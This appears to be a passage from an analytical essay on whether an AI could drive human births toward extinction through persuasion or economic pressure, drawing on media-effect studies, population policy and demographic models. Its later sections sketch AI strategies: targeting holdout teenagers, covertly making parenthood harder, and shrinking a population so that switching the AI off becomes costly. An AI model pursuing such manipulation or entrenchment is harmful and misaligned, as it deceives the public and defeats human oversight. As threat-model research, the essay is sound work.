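fewer children on average. The researchers attribute about 7 per cent of Brazil's fall in fertility to television, which leaves 93 per cent for everything else.

Some evidence suggests that the soap operas mattered, not just having a television. In areas with the signal, there was a 33 per cent chance that the 20 most popular names for newborns included the name of a main character from that year's soap operas, compared with 8.5 per cent elsewhere. A rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect on births. La Ferrara and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because their data can't fully separate the effect of the programmes from that of the network's arrival.

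Women under 25 showed no clear response. The yearly chance of a birth fell by 8 per cent among women aged 25 to 34 and by 11 per cent among those aged 35 to 44, so women seem to have stopped having children earlier rather than started later. That suggests they had smaller families and probably wanted fewer children, though the census did not record how many they wanted. But viewers did not copy the childless heroines. In 1991, as in 1970, the average Brazilian woman had one child by the age of 24.

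### Cable television in India

The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster studied 180 Indian villages between 2001 and 2003, a period in which 21 of them got cable television. Within a year of its arrival, women were less likely to be pregnant, less likely to want their next child to be a boy and less accepting of husbands who beat their wives. NBER's *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* quotes Jensen and Oster as suggesting that television persuades because people copy what looks desirable, "without the need for an explicit appeal to do so".

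Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the same data and reproduced most of the results, but they doubt how reliable those results are. Only 21 villages gained cable during the study, too few to reliably detect effects of the size reported, typically between 5 and 20 per cent. In a study that small, a larger share of the significant findings will be flukes. They also found that cable had almost no effect on the attitudes or autonomy of women without schooling, who made up 54 per cent of the sample. In Brazil, by contrast, the effect on births was strongest among the least educated. One possible reason is that uneducated women in India watched less television. Even in villages with cable, only 38 per cent of those without a set at home watched every week.

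The Indian study can't show whether women wanted fewer children. It measured fertility by whether a woman was pregnant at the time of the survey, and over three years that measure can't distinguish women who were postponing a child from women who had decided against one.

### A reality show about teenage mothers

MTV's reality series *16 and Pregnant*, which began in 2009, followed American teenagers through pregnancy and early motherhood. Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that the show reduced teenage births by 4.3 per cent, which was 24 per cent of the total decline over the period. They also found signs in Google searches and tweets that it had increased interest in contraception and abortion.

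The show aired everywhere at once, so Kearney and Levine couldn't compare areas with and without it. Instead, they compared areas where MTV had been more or less popular before the series began, expecting the show to have more viewers where MTV was already popular. This method works only if teenage births in the two kinds of area would have followed parallel trends without the show. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, extended the data further back and found an "effect" long before the first episode, so something else was probably pushing births down in the areas with many MTV viewers.

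In *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, the same critics re-examined the searches and tweets. Once they included the months without new episodes, the link between the show and interest in teenage pregnancy became insignificant or negative. Kearney and Levine's *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (2016) had already answered an earlier version of the main critique, but the early "effect" is a serious problem for anyone relying on the 4.3 per cent figure.

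Even if the original estimate is right, it mainly concerns when people have children, because a girl who watches the show and decides not to become a mother at 16 may still want to become one at 26.

### Radio in Burkina Faso

*Mass Media and Contraception Use* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2026) has the strongest design, a randomised experiment in rural Burkina Faso. Eight of 16 local radio stations, chosen at random, broadcast a family planning campaign for two and a half years, with ten 90-second spots a day and three hour-long phone-in shows a week. The researchers also gave radios to a random selection of women who had none at home, in areas with and without the campaign, which let them separate the effect of the campaign from the effect of having a radio.

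In campaign areas, 5.1 percentage points more women used modern contraception than the 29.5 per cent who did elsewhere. Economists convert such results into a persuasion rate, the share of people who changed their behaviour among those who heard the message and weren't already doing what it recommended. About 70.5 per cent of women were not using contraception, and 89.5 per cent in campaign areas often listened to the radio, so the rate was

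0.051 / (0.705 × 0.895) ≈ 0.081

or about 8 per cent. The share of women who had given birth in the previous year was 15.9 per cent in campaign areas and 17.4 per cent elsewhere. That is a fall of about 9 per cent, but the evidence for it is weaker than for contraception. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, and the researchers had not named births as an outcome in advance. One of the three also works for the organisation that ran the campaign, although she did not handle the data.

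The campaign corrected false beliefs about contraception but did not change how many children women considered ideal. The share who thought modern contraception causes sterility fell from 26 to 17 per cent. The women who responded mostly already used contraception on and off or wanted no more children, and those with no unmet need for it did not respond. In a broad sense the campaign improved access, because it removed a fear that had kept women from using contraceptives their clinics already stocked. But such a campaign can lower the number of children women have only to the number they want. In rural Burkina Faso in 2010, that would have meant a fall from an average of 6.7 children to 5.9.

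Having a radio without the campaign reduced contraceptive use by 4.6 percentage points, the opposite of what the Brazilian and Indian studies would predict. It did not change the number of children women wanted. Glennerster and colleagues suggest that media exposure moves people towards the behaviour of the typical audience member. Soap operas and cable television brought poor and rural viewers into a national audience with smaller families, whereas local radio in Burkina Faso carried call-in shows on which neighbours condemned family planning.

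If they are right, an AI could lower births in high-fertility regions just by making the habits of low-fertility regions more familiar. This would stop working as family sizes became similar everywhere, which would happen before births reached zero because the typical family in almost every society has children. To lower births further, the AI would have to promote a way of life that few people could see around them.

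### When governments apply pressure

In the 1970s China's government campaigned for later marriages, longer gaps between births and fewer children, and from 1980 it limited most urban couples to one child. It enforced the limits with fines, compulsory contraception and, at times, forced abortions and sterilisations. Officials have claimed that the programme prevented 400 million births.

The sociologists Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Cai Yong dispute this in *Challenging Myths about China's One-Child Policy* (2015). China's total fertility rate had already dropped from nearly six to below three before the one-child policy began, and births also fell steeply in other Asian countries without such a policy. The demographer Daniel Goodkind defends a figure close to the official one. In *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (2017), he compares China with similar countries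 and concludes that its population in 2015 was 360 to 520 million smaller than it would have been without the restrictions. Part of the disagreement is about what to count, because Goodkind includes the effects of the 1970s campaign and the children that people who were never born would have had.

*The Limits (and Human Costs) of Population Policy* (Babiarz, Ma and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the earlier campaign alone lowered China's total fertility rate by 0.88 births per woman, or about 28 per cent of the country's modern decline. This is several times the share that television explains in Brazil, but officials in China could punish couples who weren't convinced. The estimate is therefore evidence of what coercion can do, and we can learn little from it about how much argument alone would have lowered fertility.

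China relaxed its birth limits, allowing all couples to have two children from 2016 and three from 2021, but annual births fell from about 17.9 million in 2016 to 9.5 million in 2024. Since 2025 the government has paid parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three.

Other governments have had modest results with similar measures. South Korea's total fertility rate fell to 0.72 in 2023 after well over a decade of costly programmes, then rose slightly to 0.75 in 2024. Hungary offers large loans and tax breaks to families, and its rate rose from about 1.2 in 2011 to 1.6 in 2021 before falling back to about 1.4. Births might have fallen further without the money, so it wasn't necessarily wasted. Payments can also bring forward births that couples were already planning, which makes a programme look more successful at first than it is.

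An AI that wanted fewer births would have an easier task than the campaigns to raise them, since births are already falling in most countries. But the results of those campaigns also give some reason to doubt that it would succeed. Couples evidently don't base this decision on what an authority wants, even when the authority offers them money.

### Fewer births without any argument

Most of Brazil's decline had nothing to do with what people saw on television, and South Korea's happened while its government was urging people to have children. Anyone who worries about AI and births could therefore argue that AI would lower births as a side effect of changing how people meet, work and spend their evenings, rather than through persuasion. This could happen without any system having that goal, and people would have no message to distrust or reject.

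Economic insecurity is the best-documented part of the case. *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025) reviews research showing that unemployment and unstable contracts lead people to have fewer children. When manufacturing jobs disappeared, marriage and births declined, especially among less educated men. In the United States, industrial robots made men less attractive as husbands, and more children were born outside marriage. AI could have a similar effect on office workers. Adserà adds that people who keep their jobs may have to work longer hours under closer monitoring, and may put off parenthood as a result.

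The argument about companions and entertainment is more speculative. Daniel Hess makes it in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, published by the Institute for Family Studies. The institute promotes marriage and family life, and Hess campaigns for higher birth rates, so both have an interest in treating low births as a crisis. He points out that births fell after modern contraception, television and smartphones spread, and he expects AI to continue the pattern. Chatbot users get endless patience without having to give anything in return, which a new boyfriend or girlfriend can't match. Even people who would never call a chatbot a partner might spend evenings talking to one instead of going out.

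Hess also quotes the sociologist Alice Evans, who describes a "double squeeze" in which AI cuts graduates' wages while offering them affection on demand. The two effects could reinforce each other, because a man who can't find a decent job has less to offer a partner and more reason to stay at home with an AI whose affection doesn't depend on his having one.

Some of Hess's evidence is weak. He notes that many thinkers link the fall in births since 2007 to the iPhone, which appeared that year, but a worldwide financial crisis began at nearly the same time. He also notes that the Amish groups with the most children avoid phones completely, but groups that strict about phones are probably strict about much else, including what they teach about marriage. He acknowledges that he has no data on companions. Even if many people try a companion app, someone would still have to show that users go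 on to date, marry or have children less often than similar people who don't use one, and then rule out that loneliness led them to the app.

Still, none of these causes would need to be large. If insecurity, companions and better entertainment each reduced births by a tenth, a total fertility rate of 1.6 would fall to

1.6 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.17

The figures are invented, but South Korea is already well below the result.

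Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) generalize this idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less and have less reason to look after them. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI seizing power. Each company or ministry replaces people because its competitors are doing so, and people gradually lose the means to object.

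Their argument is about human influence in general, but it also applies to births. Governments now pay for schools, childcare and parental leave partly because they need future workers and taxpayers. A state that got most of its revenue from AI would lose that motive. Employers would have less reason to accommodate parents, and entertainment companies would still compete for the time that children take up. Parenthood could get a little harder every year even if no one tried to discourage it.

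This account explains how births might fall by half better than any account based on persuasion by argument, because it relies on forces that have already lowered births in many countries. It is weaker at explaining how births would fall to zero. Voters who want children could demand state support, for as long as voting still has an effect. Losing work might also free people to do other things, which for many would include raising a family.

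### How AI could make parenthood easier

Adserà doesn't predict whether births will rise or fall, because most of the forces she describes could work in either direction. She cites a survey in which 65 AI experts in Japan and Britain estimated, on average, that machines could take over 39 per cent of the time people spend on unpaid domestic work within ten years. The estimate was 44 per cent for housework but only 28 per cent for looking after people. Hess is more pessimistic and writes that no robot can replace a human babysitter.

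Clinics already use AI to select embryos and improve other steps of IVF. Better success rates would help people who want a child but can't have one, though perhaps mainly those who can pay. Remote work could make it easier to combine a job with a baby, or it could extend work into family time.

AI could also help people find partners. Adserà reports that highly educated women in Germany were less likely than others to marry a partner they met offline but more likely to marry one they met online, partly because it was easier to find men online who shared their views on equality. Couples who met online also tended to divide routine housework more equally, and an unequal division discourages women from having children. But dating apps tend to match people with similar education, which may leave those with little schooling and insecure jobs with fewer chances of finding a partner.

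Chatbots may even be persuading some people to have children. Hess quotes a post on X claiming that ChatGPT is turning young women in favour of having children. The post is an anecdote and probably half a joke, but a chatbot that encourages whatever its user hopes for would encourage many people to start a family.

### What would count as persuasion

Losing a job to AI may stop a couple from having a child, but it is not persuasion, because nobody has communicated anything to them about children. Brazil's soap operas are closer to persuasion because they communicated a picture of family life, though their plots did not have to argue for small families. Some of their writers, whom the military government had censored elsewhere, used them to promote new values.

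AI companions are hard to classify because they work through conversation. A man who talks to a chatbot every night instead of meeting people loses time to it, as he might to a video game. If the chatbot keeps telling him that relationships end badly, it is persuading him. He may end up childless in either case, and birth records would not show whether lost time or persuasion was the cause.

Other evidence might tell the two apart:

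| What to look at | If AI is persuading people | If AI is changing their circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| The number of children people want | Falls before births do | Stays much the same while births fall |
| Better jobs, housing or childcare | Make little difference | Bring some births back |
| Who has fewer children | People who talk with the AI, whatever their income | People who lose work or time, even if they never use it |
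| What the AI says about families | Changes the size of the effect | Makes no difference |

The Burkina Faso campaign persuaded women that contraception was safe but, by the first of these tests, did not persuade them to want smaller families. The test can mislead over longer periods because people may adapt their preferences to their circumstances. High rents, for example, could reduce the number of children people want.

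A randomised experiment on what the AI says would be more reliable. Researchers could give one group a companion that occasionally disparages family life, a second group an equally entertaining one that doesn't, and a third group no companion. If both groups with companions dated less than the group without, the time they spent with the AI would be a likely cause. If the group that heard the disparaging remarks dated even less than the other companion group, that difference would be due to persuasion. The comparison between Globo and its rival in Brazil was a rough version of this experiment, since people spent their evenings watching both networks but only Globo's programmes seem to have affected births. Few ethics committees would approve an experiment designed to put people off having families, but researchers could instead have one of the companions speak well of family life.

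Neither column of the table fits an AI that deliberately lowers births by making life harder for parents. Russell's climate system, if it ran a country's economy, could let rents rise near good schools and schedule shifts so that nobody could pick up a child at four o'clock. In surveys, people would say they still wanted children but couldn't manage to have them, whether or not the AI intended to lower births. To determine its intention, investigators would have to examine how the system chose between plans, in particular whether it gave fewer births a positive score.

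## How many people would have to be persuaded, and for how long

Most people still had children under all the broadcasts and policies that have lowered births. How much further an AI would have to lower births depends on how many people continue to have children, how many children each of them has, and how long this continues.

A simple model gives a rough idea. Count time in generations of about 30 years, and let F be the total fertility rate. If N people are alive now, the number alive one generation later is about

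N × F / 2.1

because 2.1 children per woman keep a population constant. The model ignores people's ages and any change in how long they live.

Suppose that women everywhere have one child on average. In a simple model, the population falls from 8 billion to 3.8 billion after one generation and about 200 million after five. It drops below 10,000 after about 18 generations, or 550 years. An epidemic or a famine might wipe out so small a population. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) uses a more detailed model that follows each year's births as people age. At one child per woman, it projects that annual births would halve from 20 million to 10 million in 35 years. The simple model gives 28 years, so it slightly overstates the speed of the decline.

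Suppose that 99 per cent of people have no children, but the other 1 per cent average three and all their descendants do the same. These 80 million people would multiply by about 1.43 each generation and reach 8 billion after about 13 generations, or 390 years. Even 10,000 people would reach 8 billion in about 1,140 years. So an AI that limited everyone to one child would do more lasting damage than one that persuaded 99 per cent of people to have none.

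### The point of no return

If births stopped completely, people could still change their minds for 45 to 50 years, until the last girls born were too old to have children. In practice they would have less time, because after 40 years the youngest women would be 40, many of them could no longer conceive, and nobody would have delivered a baby in that time.

Frozen embryos could postpone the deadline, perhaps by ten years or more, because women can carry a donated embryo after menopause with hormone treatment. An artificial womb that could carry a baby to term would postpone it further, for as long as some adults were fit to raise a child, or indefinitely if machines could raise children. Both technologies would make the AI's task harder, since a few people who changed their minds late could start having children again.

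Stopping births completely would take the shortest campaign, but no one could lapse. The effect of one conversation with an AI on political opinions mostly disappears within ten months, whereas the youngest women would have to stay convinced for about 30 years. Suppose a billion women are persuaded, but one in 1,000 has a child in any given year because her contraception fails or she changes her mind. There would still be a million births a year, compared with about 140 million in 2022.

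### Why the last holdouts are the hardest

An AI that tried to persuade everyone in rounds would win over a smaller share of the remaining people each time, because those who are easy to convince would be persuaded first. That would leave people who had resisted every argument so far and people the AI had never reached. If it could keep winning over half of the remaining people in each round, it would convince everyone after 33 rounds, because 8 billion halved 33 times is less than one.

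Suppose 99 per cent of people have an even chance of giving in each round, while the other 1 per cent are stubborn and have only a one in 100 chance. After 33 rounds, about 57 million stubborn people would remain. If each round took a year, the AI would persuade 1 per cent of them annually. But if they had three children per woman, and those children were equally stubborn, the group would otherwise grow by about 1.2 per cent a year, so its numbers would slowly rise.

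Some people would also be hard to reach. In *Amish fertility in the United States*, Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff identified members of the Amish, a strict Christian community, in a national survey partly by the lack of a telephone at home. A superintelligence could send people to persuade them in person, but these visitors would have to be welcome, and they would be asking people to give up having children, which many regard as a religious duty.

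### Do children copy their parents?

The calculation with stubborn holdouts assumes that their children take after them. In most populations the resemblance in family size is weak. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* (Murphy, 2013) compared how many siblings people had with how many children they had, and found a median correlation of 0.14 across countries. Each extra sibling was associated with about 4 per cent more children, so someone from a family of six children would have about 17 per cent more than someone from a family of two. In France, *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that the connection was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s.

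If parents pass on the wish for children this weakly, the AI doesn't need to convince nearly everyone at once. Suppose it persuades 90 per cent of each new generation to have no children, whoever their parents were, and the rest average three. Each generation is then a seventh the size of the one before, and the population falls below 10,000 in about 210 years. But the AI has to repeat its success seven times, with people whose parents it failed to persuade.

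Jason Collins and Oliver Richards expect inheritance to matter much more. They argue, in an abstract reproduced in First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up*, that genes for having more children will come to dominate, and that fertility will usually return to above replacement within a few generations. They were trying to explain a rise in birth rates in rich countries that has since reversed. Geruso and Spears cite an estimate that where the total fertility rate is below 3, differences in family size between parents raise the next generation's rate by only 4 per cent on average. That would lift a rate of 1.66 to about 1.73.

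Culture can have the same effect as genes. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* reviews a model by Kolk and colleagues in which people who prefer large families eventually make up most of the population if children reliably inherit that preference. In the model, low fertility lasts only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing. A superintelligence might be good at supplying these, since it could offer each generation new reasons and role models.

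### The Amish and the Shakers

Strict religious communities pass on the practice of having large families far more reliably than most populations do. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 421,200 Amish in North America in June 2026 and that their number doubles about every 20 years. At that pace they would reach 8 billion in about 285 years, though they almost certainly won't. Geruso and Spears ask how the social pressure that holds a small group together could still work on hundreds of millions of people, and where so many people would live.

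The Shakers, a Christian sect that came to America from England in 1774, were celibate, so they relied on converts and on orphans, many of whom left when they grew up. The sect had several thousand members at its height in the 19th century, and only a handful remain. The Shakers are good evidence that a belief can lead people to give up having children for life. But the belief made it harder for the sect to last, because every new member had to come from parents who didn't share it.

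The Amish population has grown almost entirely through births. Cory Anderson, who studies it, told Penn State that researchers had found only 154 outsiders who joined in the past 70 or 80 years. People an AI persuaded to stop having children would, like the Shakers, produce no next generation of their own. Unless the AI persuaded everyone, the next generation would consist entirely of children whose parents it had not persuaded.

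### Why large families may not last

Children can leave, however. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Research Note*, show that a community with large families doesn't necessarily grow. If nobody joins from outside, it grows only when

p × F / 2.1 > 1

where p is the share of children who keep their parents' way of life. The table applies this to the holdouts in the example, the Amish and the Haredim, Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews. It assumes that generations are equally long in all three.

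| Group | Children per woman | Share of children who stay | Growth per generation | Share who would have to leave to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdouts in the example | 3 | 100% | × 1.4 | 30% |
| Amish | 6.1 | 85% | × 2.5 | 66% |
| Haredim in Israel | 6.5 | About 86% | × 2.7 | 68% |

The Haredi birth rate comes from Israel National News, which puts the community at about 1.45 million people, or 14.3 per cent of Israel's population. The share who stay is based on Swan (2026), who reports in *More young Israeli Jews are leaving the Charedim than previously thought* that more than 15 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women raised as Haredim no longer identify as Haredi by age 30.

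Modest losses can greatly slow or stop the growth of a group with moderately large families. If 15 per cent of the holdouts' children left in each generation and had no children themselves, the group would need about 710 years to reach 8 billion instead of 390. If 30 per cent left, it would never grow. An AI could therefore concentrate on teenagers and ignore their parents. But to stop the Amish from growing, it would have to draw away two thirds of every generation. If it drew away 70 per cent, the community would still take about 27 generations to fall below 10,000.

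Groups with large families also tend to have fewer children over time. Arenberg and colleagues found that fertility had fallen in 46 of 48 countries, most of them developing, and in all 16 groups of Indian women they compared, which were defined by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. In the United States, women born in the 1970s had about 20 per cent fewer children than women born in the 1940s, with about the same drop among religious and non-religious women. Many groups that look like holdouts today may therefore have small families before any AI tries to persuade them.

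Anderson says the Amish, the ultra-Orthodox and perhaps a few other religious groups are the only Americans to have kept their high birth rates over the past century, and researchers don't yet have a well-tested explanation. The general decline in birth rates is a good reason not to count on any particular group to restore the world's population. It is much weaker evidence that every group would give in, and one group that didn't could be enough to prevent extinction.

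### What a smaller success could do

Persuasion alone could cause extinction only if it worked on virtually everyone for about 50 years, or on a large majority of every generation for centuries without a resistant group forming. If an epidemic killed the last few thousand people, the AI might not have to persuade them, but then persuasion alone would not have caused the extinction. The model also leaves out any reaction from governments, parents and rival AI systems, which would have plenty of time to respond.

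Shrinking humanity is much easier, because birth rates are already low. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put the global rate at 2.3 children per woman. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports a newer paper's estimate that the rate is already below replacement and its projection that the population will peak in 2056. Geruso and Spears (2026) write in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that lifetime births have not rebounded anywhere they have fallen low. In earlier work, they counted 27 countries where average lifetime births per woman had dropped below 1.9, and in none of them had the average risen above 2 again. An AI that wanted fewer people might only have to discourage a recovery, and its influence would be hard to distinguish from the existing trend.

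Even mildly low fertility has a large effect over the long run. If the whole world settled at 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020, Geruso and Spears calculate that fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. At a rate of 1.0, the number would be about 20 billion. They use the calculation to show how quickly humanity could become small enough to be vulnerable, and don't expect the decline to continue until no one is left.

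They give the example of an asteroid that will kill everyone unless people pay to deflect it. Deflecting it costs the same however many people there are. A tax of 0.1 per cent on 10 billion people raises more than a tax of 50 per cent on 10 million equally rich people. A smaller population would also have fewer specialists, such as the molecular biologists who develop vaccines.

A smaller, older population might also be easier to control. With few young workers and many old people, a country could come to rely on AI for nursing, food and electricity, and switching the AI off would then cause serious harm. This is more speculative, because a superintelligence that could already persuade billions of people might not need to reduce their number first. The advantage would matter more for a weaker system, which could become much more secure after a few decades of low births.
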